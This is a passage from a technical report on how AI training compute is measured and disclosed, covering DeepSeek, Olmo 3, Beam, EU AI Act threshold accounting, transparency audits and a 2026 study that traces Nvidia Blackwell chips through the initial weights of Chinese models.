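The listing documents give only total spending. Denain and Wu calculated the final runs' share from estimated FLOP, an assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent for most training, and an assumed GPU rental price. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 alone could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, close to Z.ai's 12.3 percent. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside computing services but not its own hardware, so its true share for final runs may be lower.

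A smaller error comes from mixing the peak speeds of two H800 cards. Denain and Wu use the faster card's peak for BF16, 989 trillion FLOP/s, but the slower card's peak for FP8, 1,513 trillion FLOP/s. The FP8 figure affects only the estimated cost of MiniMax-M2, which is about 30 percent too high if MiniMax trained the model on the faster card.

Companies that follow the leaders may need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Copying can also mean training on a leader's outputs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and MiniMax's accounts would not include the compute that went into Claude.

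These ratios shouldn't be used as multipliers for one model's GPU-hours. A company's annual spending includes research for later models, products that were never released and work shared by several models, while Olmo 3's ratio covers one model family. The Olmo 3 study treats its 82 percent as corroborated because it falls within the 77 to 90 percent that the three companies spent on other work. The figures are consistent, but they measure different things.

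Experiments usually have lower utilization than final runs, because chips wait between jobs and many jobs fail, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilization of its final runs, its ratio of 9.4 in dollars would be 4.7 in FLOP. Morrison and colleagues make the same observation but write that the gap would be even larger in FLOP, which seems to be a mistake.

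The breakdown for OpenAI is already old. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. For Anthropic, Epoch AI puts 2025 research and development compute at $4.1 billion, based on press reports, but that total doesn't separate final runs from other work.

### Where a failed run belongs

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia chips after persistent technical problems. DeepSeek published no GPU-hours for the attempt.

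A failed run like this one has no obvious place in a list of costs by released model. One could charge it to the next model DeepSeek released, but that would be arbitrary if the model used none of the failed run's weights. In a company's annual accounts, the run is part of research spending, which is one reason a company's ratio can be higher than that of any of its models.

SmolLM3's restart is easier to classify, because the team abandoned one attempt and began training the same model again. Hugging Face discovered the problem after a trillion tokens. At the main run's average speed, those tokens would have taken 2.7 days on 384 GPUs. This is close to the three days in the table, so the restart row probably includes the abandoned attempt. Counting that attempt as final training would add 27,648 GPU-hours to the final run, remove them from the other compute, and lower the ratio from 0.58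 to 0.44.

If the team had instead returned to a checkpoint halfway through and continued, as OPT's engineers did, the main run's GPU-hours would have included the lost steps without anyone noticing.

### Post-training grows from 0.2 to more than 10 percent

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million, or 0.2 percent, so it hardly matters whether that total includes post-training. But the 147,000 hours that DeepSeek later disclosed for R1 equal 5.5 percent of V3's pretraining. In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company said that it used more than 10 percent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

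DeepSeek didn't convert that percentage into GPU-hours. If the pretraining cost refers to V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours, V3.2's post-training took more than 266,000, over 50 times as many as V3's post-training. A report that covered only V3.2's pretraining would omit a substantial part of the compute used to make the released model, even without counting any experiments.

Olmo 3 shows a similar proportion and gives the hours behind it. The 32-billion-parameter Think model used about 115,000 GPU-hours after pretraining, mid-training and long-text training, equal to 11 percent of its pretraining hours. The Instruct version used about 25,000, or 2.4 percent, including 18,000 that both versions share.

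Most of the Think model's extra hours went into reinforcement learning. One group of GPUs generated answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, while another group updated the model. The second group spent about 75 percent of its time waiting for the first.

This stage therefore used only 0.4 percent as many FLOP as pretraining, although it took 9 percent as many GPU-hours. The team trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage, and counting 6 FLOP per parameter for training on each token and 2 for generating it gives 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Attention over long texts would add to this, as would answers that the team generated but didn't train on. "More than 10 percent of the pretraining cost" could thus mean a large or a small amount of arithmetic, depending on whether DeepSeek measured it in hours or in FLOP.

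### Two proposals for what to count

Laws that use compute thresholds need a rule for which compute to count. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models have additional obligations, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to leave some compute out of the total.

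In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want developers to count all the compute they use to develop the final system, including abandoned branches, data preparation and repeated calculations. They are most concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a large teacher model, then uses less compute to train a second model on its outputs. If only the second model's training counts, the developer can hide most of the compute by using it to train the teacher.

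They let developers exclude resources that others have already released openly, since anyone can use those for free, and work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. They would let regulators withdraw the first exclusion for anything the developer itself released within about six months before starting the project. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude the compute used to train it.

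Under the remaining principles, developers may use reasonable estimates but must submit an itemized report that auditors can check. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update both regularly. The thresholds are separate because text written by people is expensive but needs no compute, while generated text is cheap but needs compute. Casper and colleagues admit that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that benefits several models, and rely on the itemized reports to show how the developer handled them.

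The European Commission (2025) adopted a narrower rule in its July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models. Developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps ten, it must count all 100. If it merges several sets of weights, it must count the compute used to train each one. This would cover both fine-tuning runs that the Allen Institute merged to make its 32-billion-parameter model.

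The Commission lets developers leave out:

- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them, and failed attempts at data generation whose results the developer discards
- the training of teacher models used for distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers
- evaluations that don't improve the model
- recomputation to save memory
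- the generation of data that is publicly accessible

Casper and colleagues had credited an earlier Commission draft with counting the training of teacher models. The final text explicitly excludes it, which leaves open the loophole they considered most important. The Commission's rule is easier to apply, though, because a developer can usually tell which runs changed the released weights, while assigning years of experiments to one model requires judgment.

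### Calculating the total

Developers may calculate the FLOP in two ways, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The hardware-based calculation multiplies chip time, peak rate and average utilization. The architecture-based calculation multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and the Commission accepts the 6ND rule as an approximation for some large dense models. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format.

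For V3's pretraining, both calculations give about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the BF16 peak and causal attention, because DeepSeek derived its published utilization from the same FLOP count per token. The 30 percent margin covers the 26 percent difference between V3's lowest and highest FLOP totals.

The Commission's guidelines allow larger errors because they ask for average GPU utilization without defining it. Monitoring software often uses the same term for the share of time a chip is doing anything at all. If a developer entered 95 percent on that basis, the estimate for V3's pretraining would be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the correct total.

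The Commission's version of the 6ND rule uses the *total* number of parameters, which is correct for dense models but can overstate the compute of a mixture-of-experts model. Applied to V3's 671 billion parameters, it would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the legal threshold, although V3's training compute is well below the threshold.

A footnote on when the approximation is safe appears to contain an error. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. At 131,072 tokens, that threshold is about 11,000 parameters, which every language model far exceeds. Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which the Commission cites, applies the condition to the model's width instead. V3 is 7,168 units wide, so it fails the condition at 131,072 tokens, where attention takes most of its computation.

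### DeepSeek-V3 under both rules

The table applies both proposals to V3. The FLOP totals use causal attention, and the size of the ablations is Lambert's estimate.

| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | 3.70 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Context extension | Counts | Counts | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Post-training | Counts | Counts, except work that only reduces risks | At most 7 × 10^21 FLOP at pretraining speed |
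| Recomputation | Excluded | Counts | About 5% of pretraining |
| Generating answers with the R1-series model | Counts, with discarded answers, if the data isn't public | Counts | Perhaps 10^22 FLOP |
| Training the R1-series model | Excluded | Counts | Unknown |
| Ablations | Excluded if only people learned from them | Counts | 2 to 4 times the declared hours |
| Discarded runs | Excluded unless the developer reused the weights | Counts | Unknown |

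Generating answers for fine-tuning adds only 0.3 percent, even on the generous assumptions that all 1.5 million examples came from the R1-series model, that they averaged 9,000 tokens and that DeepSeek discarded nine of every ten answers. Web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models would add nothing under either proposal if the pages were already freely available.

The compute used to train V3's teacher could be a larger omission. Casper and colleagues use V3 as their example of the distillation loophole because its $6 million cost excludes R1, which makes the project look "far less costly" than it was. On DeepSeek's later figures, however, R1 would add only about 5 percent to V3's GPU-hours. The released R1 was itself built on V3, so adding its base model would count V3 twice. But V3's teacher was an earlier model in the R1 series. If DeepSeek built that teacher on V2, the base model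 would add another 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 27 percent of V3's pretraining, which would make the example stronger.

Under the Commission's rule, V3's total is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold of 10^25. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, whether V3 crosses the threshold depends on the ablations. If the experiments ran at the same speed as pretraining, Lambert's range implies a total of 1.2 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If they ran at half that speed, the total would be 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which could be above or below it.

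This doesn't mean that V3 should have been above the European threshold. Legislators chose 10^25 FLOP for a particular definition of training compute, and Casper and colleagues take no position on where a threshold should be. A regulator that adopted their broader count would have to reconsider the threshold too. It would also need the itemized report they propose, because no one can calculate the compute used for ablations from DeepSeek's three published rows of GPU-hours.

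## 2026: what new releases disclose, and disputes over which chips were used

Developers who release a model's weights usually state how many tokens they trained it on, but few publish a full account of the hardware time. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documents behind 41 releases from 17 model families, with a cutoff at the end of August 2026. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI companies disclose. The 2025 index itself, they note, found renewed declines in transparency and persistent gaps on data and compute. Four of the 24 criteria concern compute:

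| Criterion | What the developer must publish | Open-weight releases that met it (of 27) | Open-source releases that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | A total, usually in FLOP, and how the developer measured or estimated it | 0 | 2 |
| Duration | Both the elapsed time and the hardware hours | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Provider | Who supplied the computing | 6 | 11 |

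"Open-source" here means that the developer also released training code and enough about the data for others to attempt a reproduction.

The first two rows understate how many figures are public, because the criteria are strict. Meta gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1, but Islam and Zaman didn't award the point because Meta didn't explain how it got the number. Other reports gave GPU-hours but didn't make clear which training stages the hours covered.

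Data size is much better documented, with 37 of the 41 releases meeting that criterion, including 23 of the 27 open-weight ones. Outsiders can therefore calculate training FLOP for most of these models with the 6ND rule, but they usually lack a complete account of the GPU-hours to compare it with.

Newer releases were more often worse documented than better. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the total score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the compute criteria, they counted ten losses and six gains. An unchanged total can also hide changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer release gained the point for hardware and lost those for compute and provider. (Morrison and colleagues did publish Olmo 3's GPU-hours by stage, in a separate study.)

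Islam and Zaman gave DeepSeek's first three entries a score of 6, then gave V3 a 5, V3.2 a 4 and V4-Flash a 3. They based the V4-Flash score on the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All 41 releases earned the point for describing their training stages, while 37 earned the point for training objectives and 37 the point for data size. Those are probably V4-Flash's three points, so it probably earned none for compute. American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to keep quiet about their chips, but they may not explain DeepSeek's decline. Microsoft had no such reason, and the scores of its Phi models fell further, from 9 to 3 over three releases.

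The scores have some weaknesses. Older releases have had more time to accumulate documents. The audit credits earlier documentation only if the developer states that it still applies, so a developer that changed nothing but didn't say so would lose points. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the two authors checked them in turn, so the second could see the first's decisions.

### Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning

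Reflection gives the type and number of chips for one stage of Beam's training, reinforcement learning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this stage ran on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. The GB300 combines a CPU with GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. If Reflection had all 10,500 GPUs for the full four weeks, the stage took about 7.1 million GPU-hours.

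That is probably several times as many GPU-hours as pretraining took. Beam's pretraining comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. On Nvidia B300s, which have a BF16 peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, it would take 1.2 million GPU-hours at 35 percent utilization and 2.7 million at 15 percent. By contrast, post-training was 0.2 percent of the declared total for DeepSeek-V3. For a model like Beam, a figure that covered only pretraining would leave out most of the GPU time, even before counting experiments.

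The same campaign involved much less arithmetic than one would expect from its GPU-hours. Reflection doesn't give an average rollout length in its summary of the campaign. If rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens, which is a generous assumption, and generating and training on each token took 8 FLOP per active parameter, 100 million rollouts would take 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a third of the FLOP used in pretraining, and under 2 percent of what the GPUs could have done at peak. Utilization was similarly low for R1, whose chips also spent most of their time generating text.

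The 7.1 million GPU-hours, and the utilization calculated from them, also depend on what "4 weeks of training" means. If Reflection measured from the first day to the last, the period includes crashes and restarts, and perhaps days when only part of the cluster was running. If it counted only the time when training was making progress, it had the GPUs for longer than four weeks.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: just under 10^25 FLOP

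DeepSeek released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026. NVIDIA lists V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. A summary of the technical report by jianboma, a GitHub user, gives 33 trillion training tokens. The 6ND rule then yields

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure for V4-Pro is almost three times V3's pretraining compute and 3 percent below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro probably crosses the threshold once everything the Commission counts is included. Counting causal attention raised V3's total by about an eighth, and an increase a quarter as large would put V4-Pro over. Post-training also counts, and DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training used more than 10 percent as much compute as its pretraining. But the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, so an honest calculation could put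 V4-Pro on either side of the threshold.

To convert V4-Pro's training FLOP into GPU-hours, an outsider has to assume a training speed from another model. V3's pretraining achieved about 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per H800-hour, counted by the 6ND rule. At that rate, V4-Pro would have taken 7.9 million H800-hours, which would cost $16 million at DeepSeek's usual $2 per GPU-hour. The training would have lasted 160 days on the 2,048 GPUs used for V3.

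The borrowed speed is less reliable for V4 because its attention works differently. DeepSeek describes a hybrid of two methods. One compresses the stored data about earlier tokens, then compares each new token with only part of the result. The other compresses the data more heavily and compares each new token with all of it. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many FLOP as V3.2 to process one token with a million tokens in context.

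The 27 percent figure doesn't carry over to the training total, because it applies to a model in use, at the longest text it accepts, where attention dominates. Savings are smaller on shorter texts. The 6ND rule also leaves out attention, so a method that needs less compute for attention doesn't lower the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It does lower the number of hours, because V3's chips spent part of each hour on attention, which the rule doesn't count. If V4-Pro's attention took no compute and its chips otherwise matched V3's speed, the estimate would fall from 7.9 to 7.0 million H800-hours.

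Other changes could raise it again. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3, so its experts may be spread over more GPUs, with more traffic between them. Selecting which earlier tokens to compare takes time but little arithmetic. DeepSeek also adopted a different optimizer, the program that updates the parameters, and jianboma reports that the experts' parameters use FP4, a 4-bit format. Outsiders can't tell what net effect these changes have.

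### The same hours on two chips

These estimates assume H800s. A B300's peak BF16 throughput is about 2.3 times an H800's, so the choice of chip affects the estimate more than any of the uncertainties about attention. If V4-Pro had trained on B300s at V3's utilization, it would have needed about 3.5 million GPU-hours instead of 7.9 million.

The table shows how two hypothetical declarations for V4-Pro would look on each chip, using the 6ND total and the BF16 peak:

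| Declared GPU-hours | Implied utilization on H800s | Implied utilization on B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 78% | 34% |
| 7.9 million | 34% | 15% |

Checking GPU-hours against training FLOP requires knowing which chip the hours refer to, and for V3 that information came only from DeepSeek. A total of 3.5 million hours would be ordinary on B300s, but a reader who believed that DeepSeek had used H800s would reject it as nearly impossible. A company that had trained on B300s but wanted readers to think it had used H800s could pass the check by multiplying its true hours by 2.3.

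### Traces of the chip in released weights

The 2025 dispute over DeepSeek's chips relied mainly on estimates of how many it owned. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence from the models themselves in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain numerical patterns matching Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

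The method relies on how software fills a model's matrices with random-looking numbers before training. A generator produces these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the most common training software, divides the job among many parallel workers on the GPU, called threads. In DePue's simplified example, which Kasanmascheff repeats in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 threads puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

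The number of workers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 cores for Hopper, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300, with 2,048 threads per core. A Hopper chip therefore has 270,336 workers and a B300 has 303,104, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on each.

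Training changes most of these starting values, but not all. For example, a model's vocabulary often includes symbols that never occur in the training text, and their values can stay unchanged. Other values change but still resemble the originals statistically. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduce the surviving values, then tested each match on weights he had kept out of the search. He calculated that with so many attempts, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, or standard deviations above random variation. The best results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

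He also ran the software on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt, reports that a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100 reproduced none of them. For V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 did not. V3 and V4-Flash share a seed, according to Kasanmascheff, and changing it by one eliminated the matches.

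The V3 result is evidence from outside DeepSeek that V3 began on a Hopper chip, so the utilization check of the company's declared GPU-hours used the right peak rate. It can't confirm that the chip was an H800, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 leave the same pattern.

Specially configured AMD chips could also produce the Blackwell patterns. AMD's MI300X has 304 compute units, its equivalent of cores, and DePue reproduced both patterns on one with only 148 or 152 units active. He ruled out AMD for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some results differently. Of 377 surviving values on which the two disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He has no such test for the other five models, but considers AMD very unlikely because the developer would have had to configure every chip unusually. That argument is a little weaker for the four models in the 152-core group, because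 152 is exactly half of 304, and splitting a chip in two is a less arbitrary choice than switching off 156 units to leave 148.

### From the starting values to the training run

The patterns identify the chip that created the starting values. Creating them is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on another. Unemployment Labs writes that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training."

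The best support for that inference is a comparison with 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The fingerprint matched the disclosure for all 24, which suggests that developers normally create the starting values on the kind of chip they train on. Even in a random sample of that size, a match every time would be compatible with exceptions in up to about 12 percent of cases. This sample wasn't random, and companies that disclose their hardware may behave differently from those that don't.

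Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code contains mostly weights from the company's Hopper period, plus a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, so the six models come from at most five separate pretraining runs.

DePue estimated how many Blackwell GPUs each run needed. He divided the run's 6ND FLOP by the FLOP one GPU could perform at an assumed 35 percent utilization over two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

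| Model | Matching chips | Test on a physical Blackwell chip | Estimated GPUs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows identical | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | None reported | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | All 13 surviving rows matched | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | None reported | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
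| Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | None reported | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

These counts are much weaker evidence than the fingerprints, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in them. The best estimates in the table total 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs, but Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives around 12,000, and the ixbt article gives 4,500 for Kimi K3 alone. The press figures probably come from another version of the study, which The Vanguard says was revised on the day it appeared.

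Unemployment Labs supports the method by applying it to V3, which gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. This is a weak test, because the assumed utilization of 35 percent is almost exactly V3's own by the 6ND rule, and the formula has to return the right number of chips when given the right utilization and duration. The published range also depends on assuming a run of six to eight weeks, since two to three months would give only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips for V3. If DeepSeek ever declares GPU-hours for V4-Pro, readers could use the fingerprint to choose a peak rate, but comparing the hours with DePue's GPU count would only compare them with his assumptions.

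### Outside checks and the companies' responses

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he doesn't name, independently checked his results, according to *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha. Both companies compete with the four developers. Soha also cites a November 14 analysis, which found that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, not including V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had yet repeated all the tests on physical GPUs. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue provides the scripts and test data to reviewers on request. Since the weights are public and anyone can rent the chips, other researchers could confirm or refute the main results fairly cheaply.

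The Vanguard found no comment from the four developers in the coverage it reviewed. DeepSeek had also not responded in December 2025, when The Information reported that the company was building its new model with thousands of smuggled chips that had been taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said then that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Kasanmascheff says The Information's report referred to about 2,000 Blackwell chips. At 35 percent of the B300's peak throughput, 2,000 chips could have pretrained V4-Pro in about ten weeks, so the report is at least compatible with the model's size.

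Kimi K3's fingerprint matches the GB200 or GB300, which is also consistent with what Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, had alleged about Moonshot. In July 2026, he said the company had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He cited US intelligence, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, but officials published no technical evidence. Weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them. A company in Shenzhen that rents GB300s in Malaysia would leave the same pattern as one that smuggled them into China, and Tom's Hardware believes such renting is currently legal.

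Chinese developers have also tried to train without Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 before returning to Nvidia. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the model's weights. But a missing pattern doesn't show which chip was used. DePue also found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek used other hardware, generated the starting weights with different software, or trained the model so thoroughly that no recognizable starting values remained.
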